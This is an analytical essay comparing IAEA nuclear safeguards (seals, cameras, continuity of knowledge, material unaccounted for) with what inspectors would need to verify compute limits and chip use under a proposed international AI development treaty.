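# Continuity of knowledge as a design principle for verifying AI development agreements

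## What nuclear inspectors verify, and what an AI agreement would need verified

In nuclear inspection, continuity of knowledge means unbroken evidence that nobody has changed, moved or replaced an item since inspectors last verified it. Inspectors cannot be in every reactor hall and fuel store all year, so they measure once, then rely on seals, cameras and sensors until they return. Inspectors for an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would face a similar problem. They would have to establish what computers a data centre holds and what those computers have been doing, including in the weeks when no inspector was present.

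### How a safeguards agreement works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that states keep their commitments on nuclear material. Most safeguards rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire any and to let the IAEA verify this. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has told the agency about it.

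Each state keeps a national system of accounts. In its declarations, it reports its stock of nuclear material and the design of its plants, and afterwards any changes in the stock. The IAEA compares these declarations with the plant operators' own records and sends inspectors to count, measure and take samples. If two sets of records differ, or a record differs from what an inspector saw, the agency seeks an explanation. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, the agency may determine that declared material is missing. Once a year the IAEA reviews what it knows about each state and draws a conclusion, which its Director General reports to the governing board.

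That conclusion can cover both correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and completeness, meaning that the state declared everything it had to. Inspectors can test correctness by taking measurements at the declared plant. Completeness is harder to test because it concerns places that are on no list. Safeguards concentrated on declared plants until undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements. The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme, which produced a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol also report on nuclear research, on the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and on the buildings at their nuclear sites, and they open more locations to inspectors. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities.

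The IAEA still cannot draw this conclusion for most states. By its count, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The agency drew the full conclusion for 75 of the 137, and for another 61 it could vouch only for the declared material. According to the glossary, even the full conclusion cannot give absolute assurance. The IAEA aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter violations.

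### What an AI agreement might restrict

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models can have trillions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights. Both run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

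*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of what states might agree to. It comes from four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, but leave existing models in use. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections.

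The treaty's central rule limits the size of training runs and bans any above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Developers may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they accept computation as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

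The cap is low by present standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the cap, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

To verify a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia processor, and prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into such sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would still count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. At the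 declared sites, operators would accept continuous checks on how chips are used, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared jobs to see whether the results match.

The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. Unless this trend stops, a fixed cap on computation will allow more capable models each year, and smaller clusters will be enough to train a model of any given ability.

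Two round figures are enough for most calculations about such a treaty. One is the cap itself, 10^24 FLOP. The other is the speed of a chip, 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format, and 40 per cent of that is a reasonable allowance for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another. A run at the cap then takes

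10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 694,000 chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip available for one hour. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days. Sixteen would need almost five years. Scher and colleagues arrive at two years for the same sixteen chips, because they assume an 8-bit format, which doubles the H100's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. So the time a violator needs can shift by a factor of about two and a half through choices of software that no count of chips will reveal.

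Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA tries to detect three kinds of violation. Each has a fairly close counterpart in the draft AI treaty, though the pairing is an inference from the two texts. First, a state might divert declared material, as it might move registered chips out of their declared site. Second, it might hold material or run plants that it never declared, as it might hide a cluster of chips. Third, it might misuse a declared plant. The glossary's example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it and takes out the plutonium. Similarly, a data centre with permission to run an existing model might secretly train a new one on the same chips.

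Continuity of knowledge fits model weights less well. Many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already free for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty can stop people from using them. They think a treaty can still prevent extensive further training of these models, because that takes chips.

### The nuclear precedent and its critics

Several AI verification researchers, including Mauricio Baker, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, and Ben Harack with colleagues, have looked to nuclear arms control for guidance. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and others called for an "IAEA for AI", and Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued for such an agency. It would set standards for the largest training runs, monitor and inspect them, and spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power while guarding against its misuse. Belfield's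 agency would be milder than the one in the draft treaty because it would permit large training runs under supervision.

One of three objections to the analogy that Belfield reports is that the IAEA has failed and is therefore a poor model. Belfield replies that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, yet India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, built weapons anyway, and so did North Korea, which signed and left. This record is respectable for an agency that aims to make a dangerous technology safer over decades, but it is not good enough for a treaty whose drafters think that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could be fatal.

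Another objection is that AI is intangible software, whereas uranium is a metal that inspectors can weigh. Belfield accepts that the finished model is intangible but argues that the process of making it is not. The largest training runs need enormous quantities of equipment and electricity, and inspectors could monitor them as they monitor uranium enrichment in centrifuges. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. By Belfield's count, each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. This reply is persuasive as long as powerful models require chips in bulk. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if algorithms improve a great deal or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. The objection also still applies once a forbidden run has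 ended, because the product is a file.

An AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China first and most tightly, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept safeguards. Under voluntary offers, each lists civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent because the two rivals inspected each other, and Scher and colleagues draw on them as well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

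The remaining objection is political. Critics say that the great powers of 1957 agreed on how dangerous nuclear technology was, and that no such agreement exists about AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that the key states already agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that systematic testing of new models would supply the missing evidence. Events since then have supported the first claim more than the critics might have expected, but governments have not agreed on limits.

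### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no international agreement that subjects AI development to inspection is in force. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the new working groups important.

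On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Later in November Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. In China, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the dialogue next take up developers' duties before they release a system. All of this gives the two countries ways to consult and raise the alarm, but no means of checking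 what the other trains.

Whoever drafts the missing inspection rules will have to decide what happens when inspection fails because equipment breaks, governments disagree, or inspectors are kept waiting. The IAEA treats a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, and does the same with any inability to meet its objectives in a state, "regardless of the reason". It has stopped drawing conclusions for some countries with little nuclear material, because they still have an old form of agreement that gives inspectors no right of access. The draft AI treaty is stricter. If the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, it requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

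Switching the chips off prevents further use but doesn't resolve uncertainty about how they were used before. If a state removes plutonium from a store, inspectors will find less of it when they return, but if it uses a thousand chips for a forbidden training run, they will find all thousand in the right racks with the right serial numbers. Twenty-nine days without access would have been enough for such a run. This leaves open what a verifier can still claim about those days.

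## Continuity of knowledge: how an earlier measurement stays valid

Without continuity of knowledge, a measurement of nuclear material is valid only for the day an inspector made it. Bean, Blair and Pickett (2014), in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge*, require the evidence of continuity to be "uninterrupted and authentic", meaning that it has no gaps and nobody has forged it. They also stress that inspectors must attain knowledge before they can maintain it. A seal on an unmeasured drum may keep the contents unchanged, but inspectors still will not know what is inside.

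The IAEA relies on containment and surveillance to maintain its knowledge. Containment means the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance is the collection of information, either by inspectors who watch in person or by recording devices. Containment is meant to reveal access rather than block it, because an inspectorate cannot physically keep a state out of its own plutonium store. Similarly, a seal gives no physical protection and only provides evidence of interference, as Finch, Chernikova and colleagues point out in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*.

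### One container, from first measurement to next inspection

Suppose a store holds a canister of plutonium oxide. On the first visit, an inspector puts it in a neutron counter. Fission releases several neutrons at almost the same instant, and the rate at which these groups arrive indicates how much fissionable material is inside. A gamma-ray spectrum shows which isotopes are present. The inspector notes the canister's number, passes a wire through the lid and body, and joins the ends with a seal whose number and surface markings the IAEA has on file. A camera covers the room. If the store contains many canisters, the seals also prevent the operator from presenting the same one twice during the count.

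When the inspector returns some months later, the IAEA requires an examination of the container, the wire and the seal as one system, not just a check of the seal's number, because someone could cut open the container's base and weld it shut again without touching the seal. Some containers of spent fuel are too heavy to lift for this examination, so the IAEA can run a seal between the container and an immovable object. An intact seal then shows that nobody has moved the container, and the inspector does not need to examine its underside.

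The inspector also reviews the camera's pictures, using software that picks out changes in the scene, and compares any movement with what the operator declared. If everything agrees, the inspector accepts the old measurement, and the plutonium goes into this year's accounts at last year's figure without being measured again in the neutron counter. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021 on nuclear material, important plant equipment and its own instruments.

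### Seals, cameras and evidence about the equipment

The seal in this example is passive, meaning it has no power supply and keeps no record of times. Since the 1960s the IAEA's standard model has been a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over the ends of a wire and has unique markings on the inside. To verify it, an inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Its replacement, which the IAEA planned to use more widely from 2023, is an aluminium and polycarbonate device no larger than a coin. An inspector can check it at the container with a handheld reader, which also stores who attached the seal, where and when.

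An active seal contains a battery and electronics. In the model Finch and colleagues describe, laser pulses run continuously through a loop of optical fibre, and the seal stores the date, time and duration of every opening. An operator who needs regular access can open and close it, and the inspector can later compare each opening with the plant's declarations. Some active seals transmit their data, so nobody has to travel to read them. A passive seal can only show that somebody has opened the container since the last visit.

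Unlike a brass cap, electronic equipment produces data that might not be genuine. The IAEA uses authentication measures to establish that the data come from a particular device and that nobody has altered them. Encryption only stops outsiders from reading the data. An encrypted film of an empty corridor is worthless if the operator has placed a photograph of the corridor in front of the lens. The IAEA therefore also wants tamper indication, which is physical or electronic evidence that someone has tried to get at the equipment, its housing or its data. Before the agency authorises a device, its own staff or outside experts look for weaknesses in it. If an attacker gets into a component on which the device's security depends, the IAEA can no longer use the readings as independent evidence, even if they look normal.

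Equipment also breaks down on its own. Instruments send "state of health" data showing whether they are working properly, and if these messages arrive regularly, the agency can repair a fault before it has missed too much. The data limit the length of any gap in the record and establish when it began, but they do not recover what the instrument failed to record.

Where a repeat measurement would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, such as a seal and a camera, which it calls dual containment and surveillance. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that in the year to June 2025 the agency approved such a system for a dry store in Brazil, and approved the routine use of remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Two devices help most when they fail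 for different reasons, because a seal and a camera on the same power supply may both stop in a power cut.

### After a broken seal or a failed camera

The IAEA calls a broken seal an anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from a diversion or that hampers the agency in drawing its conclusion. A broken seal does not prove that anyone has removed material, since a forklift may have torn the wire or staff may have opened a hatch in an emergency. Operators must report such events by the fastest means available, unless they have agreed otherwise with the agency. The report helps to explain the event but does not restore the lost evidence. The IAEA holds that only verifying the nuclear material itself can finally resolve the anomaly, so the inspector must measure the canister in the neutron counter again.

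Until that happens, the canister's contents could change again. *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, a 2009 paper, criticises plans to install more instruments in enrichment plants for this reason. An instrument that flags abnormal material is of limited use unless that material is contained or monitored until an inspector arrives. Elsewhere the IAEA can "freeze" unmeasured material by sealing it, which preserves the material for a future measurement rather than keeping a past one valid.

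For some items, a new measurement is nearly impossible. Spent reactor fuel often stands for decades in thick-walled casks that block most of the radiation an inspector would want to measure. The German reactor safety organisation GRS rules out opening the casks for routine inspection, because this would require a shielded hot cell and remote-controlled tools. Storage sites for these casks usually have at least two layers of containment and surveillance. *Muography of spent fuel containers for Safeguards purposes*, a contribution to an IAEA symposium, describes this approach as very reliable but states that failures remain possible and that the options for checking a cask afterwards are "currently not satisfactory". The chance that continuity will fail for at least one cask grows as more casks are stored for longer.

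Physicists have tried to fill this gap with muons, particles from cosmic rays that pass through thick steel. Detectors on either side of a cask can record how its contents deflect them. *The MUTOMCA Project* (Lorenzon, Andreetto et al., 2023) reports that a team measured two casks with different loads at a German storage facility in early 2023. The operator, BGZ, has since stated that the trial showed the method can recognise dummy fuel elements, which contain no fuel. That would expose a crude substitution. But recovering knowledge of a cask's contents this way can take much more work than preserving it with a seal, which an inspector only has to visit and check.

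If inspectors cannot reach the material, they cannot determine how much of it there is. In Iran, the IAEA "cannot verify" the size of the uranium stockpile at the affected facilities, according to Fine Day Radio's *UN nuclear chief urges strict Iran checks in any deal*.

### Custody, monitoring and accountancy

Continuity of knowledge is different from a chain of custody, which is a record of who held an item and when. Trucks taking plutonium-bearing waste to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, carry a manifest for this purpose. *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories* (Haddal, Finch and colleagues, 2018) examines shipments to the plant from a site in South Carolina. Staff there check each drum's number, tags and lid, but the packing procedures do not require them to verify the nuclear material inside.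 The custody record can therefore have no gaps even if a drum's contents differ from its label. Custody records also come from the people who handle the item, and in international safeguards these people work for or under the state that the IAEA is checking.

Continuity of knowledge also does not require continuous monitoring. A brass seal can go unchecked for months because opening it at any time leaves damage that is still there when the inspector returns. Conversely, a camera that runs day and night provides no continuity if the operator can edit the film.

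Bean and colleagues argue that constant checks can give inspectors more data than they can handle without making them more confident. They borrow a rule from digital sound recording, where engineers must sample a signal at no less than twice its highest frequency to preserve it. By this rule, if a state would need twelve months to divert 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel, a check every six months would be frequent enough. Parts of a system can be checked at very different intervals. An inspector might look at an electronic seal once a month, while the seal tests itself for tampering every millisecond and its data link every few seconds.

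The analogy is helpful but holds only if the evidence lasts until the next check. Missing fuel is still missing after six months, but a forbidden 29-day training run could finish between checks and leave the chips looking untouched. Inspectors would need a device that kept a record between checks. Nuclear safeguards have a counterpart in research reactors. Unlike a seal, which shows whether an object has stayed as it was, a monitor records what the reactor has been doing. It can measure the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, and from this the IAEA can tell whether the operator might have irradiated undeclared targets to make plutonium.

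Accountancy establishes how much material there is. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA regards accountancy as the fundamental measure, complemented by containment and surveillance. Accountancy is hardest to separate from containment and surveillance in plants that process material in bulk. Bean and colleagues explain that if an operator pours the contents of one container into three others, some material remains in the first container and some sticks in pipes and filters. The total uncertainty grows even if inspectors measure each residue, nobody cheats and no seal fails. In such plants, inspectors need continuity of knowledge about the process itself, which they monitor by tracking tank levels, flow rates or load-cell readings.

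### How much an untroubled record proves

Bytchkov and Carlson write in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that every approach the IAEA has used since the 1960s rests on the assumption that a violation will produce anomalies inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors find none, they may conclude that the state is complying. Bytchkov and Carlson add that the credibility of this conclusion depends on how effective the measures are.

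A simple probability model makes the point exact. Let q be the probability, before anyone looks at the evidence, that the state diverted material during some period. Let d be the probability that the seals, cameras and other measures would have raised an alarm if it had. Assume for now that there are no false alarms. The record can then be free of alarms in two ways: either the state diverted material and escaped notice, with probability q(1 − d), or it diverted nothing, with probability 1 − q. Together these come to 1 − qd. The probability of a diversion, given no alarm, is therefore

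q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd).

If q is 5 per cent and d is 95 per cent, the result is about 0.26 per cent. If d is only 50 per cent, it is 2.6 per cent. If d is zero, because the camera was off and there was no seal, the probability stays at 5 per cent, since the absence of an alarm then provides no information.

Nobody can measure q, and two rival governments would hardly agree on it. They do not have to. In terms of odds, the model has the form

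odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − d).

With d at 95 per cent, a clean record divides anyone's odds that the state cheated by twenty. A trusting government may move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, and a suspicious one from even odds to 1 in 20. They still disagree about the state, but they can agree on how reliable the equipment is, and engineers can test d by trying to defeat the equipment.

The IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof of diversion because seals also break for innocent reasons. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of periods. With q at 5 per cent and d at 95 per cent, a broken seal then raises the probability of a diversion to 50 per cent, which justifies a new measurement but not an accusation. Bean and colleagues ask, without answering, how inspectors should judge a broken seal when a camera in the same area shows nothing suspicious. In this model, an independent camera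 that would have caught 90 per cent of diversions, and never gives a false alarm, lowers the probability from 50 to about 9 per cent, which is still above the initial 5 per cent.

### Confidence over time

The value of d depends on more than the device itself. Bean and colleagues say that confidence in continuity depends on the initial knowledge, the time since the measurement, the frequency of checks, the failure rate of the equipment and the actions of an adversary. On their account, confidence is highest just after a measurement and then declines. Each check raises it again, a failure causes a sudden drop, and below some threshold only a full new measurement is enough. They cite an earlier calculation for two seals, in which the chance of detecting interference varied widely between inspections for the passive seal but stayed high throughout for the active seal, which checks itself far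 more often.

As a first approximation, they multiply the factors for a single method, so that one complete failure reduces confidence in that method to zero. For several methods they propose a weighted average, which is an odd choice because adding a weaker method lowers the result. If a seal deserves 95 per cent confidence and a camera 60 per cent, equal weights give 77.5 per cent, less than the seal alone. If the two figures were instead independent chances of detection, the pair would miss only 2 per cent of diversions (5 per cent of 40 per cent), and d would be 98 per cent. The three authors call their formula a significant simplification and warn that methods may fail together.

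They have a better case against the IAEA's rule for dual systems. As they read it, the result is acceptable only if both devices worked, so continuity is lost entirely if either one fails. They would accept reduced confidence instead, which might spare inspectors a costly new measurement. But they do not weigh one advantage of the strict rule, which is that an operator cannot disable one device and then argue that the other was good enough.

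The main weakness of any such model is that the inspected party can choose when to carry out a diversion. Suppose a camera with a 95 per cent chance of detection is out of order for one week in twelve. If diversions happened at random times, the average d would still be 87 per cent, and a quarter without alarms would lower the probability of a diversion from 5 to about 0.7 per cent. But if the operator knows about the outage and waits for it, d is zero, so the average should not be used when the operator can see the schedule.

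The operator may also have caused the outage. Suppose that a state planning to divert material would disable the camera half the time, and that innocent failures occur in 5 per cent of periods. If inspectors initially put the probability of diversion at 5 per cent, the outage alone raises it to about 34 per cent. An access gap is neutral evidence only if it is unrelated to whether the state is hiding something, and inspectors often cannot know this.

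A high d should also help the verifier by reducing q, because a state that expects to be caught may decide not to try. But small doubts accumulate. If the state had an independent 5 per cent chance of diverting material each year, and d remained at 95 per cent, then after twenty years without an alarm there would still be a probability of about 5 per cent that at least one diversion had gone unnoticed. This gives inspectors a reason to remeasure items from time to time where they can.

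### What inspectors can measure again

In safeguards for waste repositories, how much protection the evidence needs depends largely on whether inspectors can measure the material again. Haddal and colleagues consider it unlikely that drums on their way to New Mexico would need dual containment and surveillance, because if a seal failed on the road, inspectors could set the drum aside at the receiving area and verify it again. They can no longer do this once the drum is underground, and the IAEA requires dual measures for material that inspectors cannot reach to verify again.

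A repository for spent fuel is the extreme case, because inspectors would never see the fuel again after the repository closes. Finch and colleagues write of an "unprecedented reliance" on continuity of knowledge, from the last measurement of the fuel until the mine closes and beyond. After closure, the rock itself is the containment, and the state must declare a zone around the repository in which nobody may dig. Inspectors would watch the surface and might use seismic instruments to listen for undeclared tunnelling.

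The IAEA tries not to miss the last chance to measure. It has defined a near-real-time system that compares an operator's declarations with data from the agency's instruments before an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. The system does not notify the operator that welding can go ahead until the required data are complete and consistent, so a discrepancy shows up while an inspector can still look inside.

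These practices imply that every claim must rest either on something inspectors can measure again or on a record without gaps, and that designers must know which, though none of the nuclear studies states the principle in quite this form. A failed seal causes delay and expense if inspectors can repeat the measurement, but the failure may be permanent if they cannot. For measurements that cannot be repeated, designers therefore need to provide independent devices, frequent checks that the devices work, and a rule for what happens when the record stops.

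Even if the object still exists, a new measurement must be able to reveal the violation in question. Weighing a canister shows whether plutonium is missing today, but not whether someone removed it last month and put it back. AI chips, which the nuclear studies do not discuss, raise the same problem. A new count can confirm that the chips are present, but only a record from last month can show how they were used then.

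## Material balance accounting and the limits of measurement

In material balance accounting, inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material that a plant should contain, according to its records, with the amount the operator can find. James Lovett, a former IAEA official writing in Physics and Society (1990), likens this to a bank audit because the plant, like a bank, draws up a statement that examiners then check for errors and falsifications. Unlike a bank, which can account for every cent, a plant that dissolves, filters and dries plutonium never finds exactly the amount in its books. The normal size of this mismatch determines how much plutonium a state could remove unnoticed.

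### The balance equation

The IAEA divides nuclear plants into material balance areas. It draws the boundaries so that the operator can determine how much material crosses them in each transfer and how much is inside at each stocktaking. The time between consecutive stocktakings, usually about a year, is the balance period.

At each stocktaking the operator establishes the physical inventory, which is the sum of all quantities on hand, whether measured directly or estimated from measurements. The book inventory is the amount that ought to be there: the previous physical inventory, adjusted for every increase and decrease since. Subtracting the physical inventory from the book inventory gives the material unaccounted for (MUF):

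MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period and PE the one at the end. X is the sum of all increases, such as deliveries, and Y the sum of all decreases, such as shipments and measured waste. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships or discards 7,930 kg, the books show 570 kg. If the operator then finds 540 kg, MUF is 30 kg. A negative MUF means that the operator found more than the books show. The next period begins from the measured 540 kg, so the new balance does not include the missing 30 kg.

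A state that has removed plutonium can leave the books correct and hope that inspectors will put the shortfall down to measurement error. Alternatively, it can claim that the plutonium is still in its containers, which keeps MUF close to zero. To expose this, inspectors have to measure containers themselves, and the IAEA uses a formula to decide how many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers the state would have to empty to obtain the amount that matters. If a store holds 100 cans of 2 kg each, a state must empty four to obtain 8 kg, and inspectors who accept a 10 per cent chance of missing this must measure 44 cans. The formula assumes that the instrument detects every can with missing material. If the state instead takes 80 grams from each of the 100 cans, every can in the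 sample will be short, but the instrument must be able to detect a 4 per cent shortfall.

Inspectors must also check the entries for waste and radioactive decay, because an operator could use them to produce any MUF it liked. Such entries can be hard to judge. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan, which had been dissolving spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium since 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel should have contained. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to scraps of fuel cladding and 29 kg to decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Kuperman and his co-authors doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

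### Countable items and bulk material

In a reactor or a fuel store, the nuclear material stays inside numbered fuel assemblies that nobody opens. For countable items like these, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other value points to a clerical mistake or a missing item, and inspectors have to find out which.

Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid. The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) at these plants to differ from zero even if everyone is honest, because measurements have errors and residues stay in pipes and filters. In a statement quoted by the news site edie, BNFL, which ran Britain's reprocessing plants, compared its figures, which show a gain in some years and a loss in others, to those of gold refiners, who never recover exactly the amount they estimated in the ore.

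By analogy, AI chips are items. The computation they perform is closer to bulk material, because someone has to measure it.

The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects for each type of bulk plant when an operator closes a material balance. These values are relative standard deviations based on operating experience up to the 1970s.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
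| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Whether an error of 1 per cent is tolerable depends on how much material a state needs for a weapon. The IAEA measures this in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below that level. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. An error of 1 per cent amounts to more kilograms at a larger plant, but the significant quantity stays the same.

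### How much plutonium could go missing

The standard example is the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project there, gives the figures in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009), a report for an international panel of experts. The plant can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and about 1 per cent of that, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would therefore be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 8,000 kg is a design figure, and Japan recovered no plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to the industry body JAIF.

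If nobody has diverted anything, MUF should follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kg. Inspectors need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, the threshold is

1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg.

The MUF of 30 kg in the earlier example would therefore not trigger an alarm. If the state takes 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, the whole curve moves up by 8 kg, a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability that MUF exceeds the threshold rises only from 5 to about 6 per cent. In the odds form used earlier for seals and cameras, a year without an alarm reduces the odds that the state took 8 kg by only about 1 per cent.

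To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the loss must lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is 33 significant quantities. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists gives the same rule in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). He cites Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho in 1990, which implies a slightly smaller throughput. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the example in the IAEA's glossary, the first figure would be 318 kg.

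Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms. This would help them detect large diversions but would hardly help with small ones. Even if they accepted a false alarm in one out of every five years without a diversion, they would detect a loss of 8 kg only 23 per cent of the time.

More accurate measurement would help more. For a while the IAEA judged large reprocessing plants by an easier goal, the smallest loss it expected accounting to detect, about 250 kg. Lovett, in Physics and Society, objected that this goal rested on the instruments of the late 1960s. The agency had decided not to update it because a stricter goal would penalise operators who adopted better methods. Lovett considered an uncertainty of 0.3 per cent realistic, which would lower the detectable loss to about 75 kg. Johnson was less optimistic about Rokkasho, acknowledging in 2006 that even 0.7 or 0.8 per cent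 would leave the system far from its goal, as Kuperman and colleagues report. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability, a single yearly balance at a plant this size would need an uncertainty of no more than 0.03 per cent.

### Sudden and gradual diversion

The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, and protracted if it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period. For separated plutonium, the agency's traditional goal has been to detect an abrupt diversion within a month and a protracted one within a year of its start. A yearly balance, however accurate, is too slow to meet the one-month goal.

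More frequent balances reduce both the delay and the size of the error. Rokkasho would process about 154 kg of plutonium in one week, and a 1 per cent error on that is 1.5 kg. By the same rule as before, inspectors could then detect an abrupt loss of about 5 kg. Miller reached a similar conclusion, but Lyman points out that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment.

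Operators can avoid these shutdowns with near-real-time accountancy, in which they measure or estimate the plutonium while it is still moving through the plant. Lovett thought they could do this every few days because most of the plutonium sits in buffer tanks, where instruments can determine its volume and concentration. He cites Gupta and Bicking's estimate that the method could detect a loss of 18 kg in a week or 24 kg over a year. The weekly figure is higher than the 5 kg from the simple calculation partly because that calculation leaves out the error in measuring the tanks' contents, which does not shrink when the balance period is shortened.

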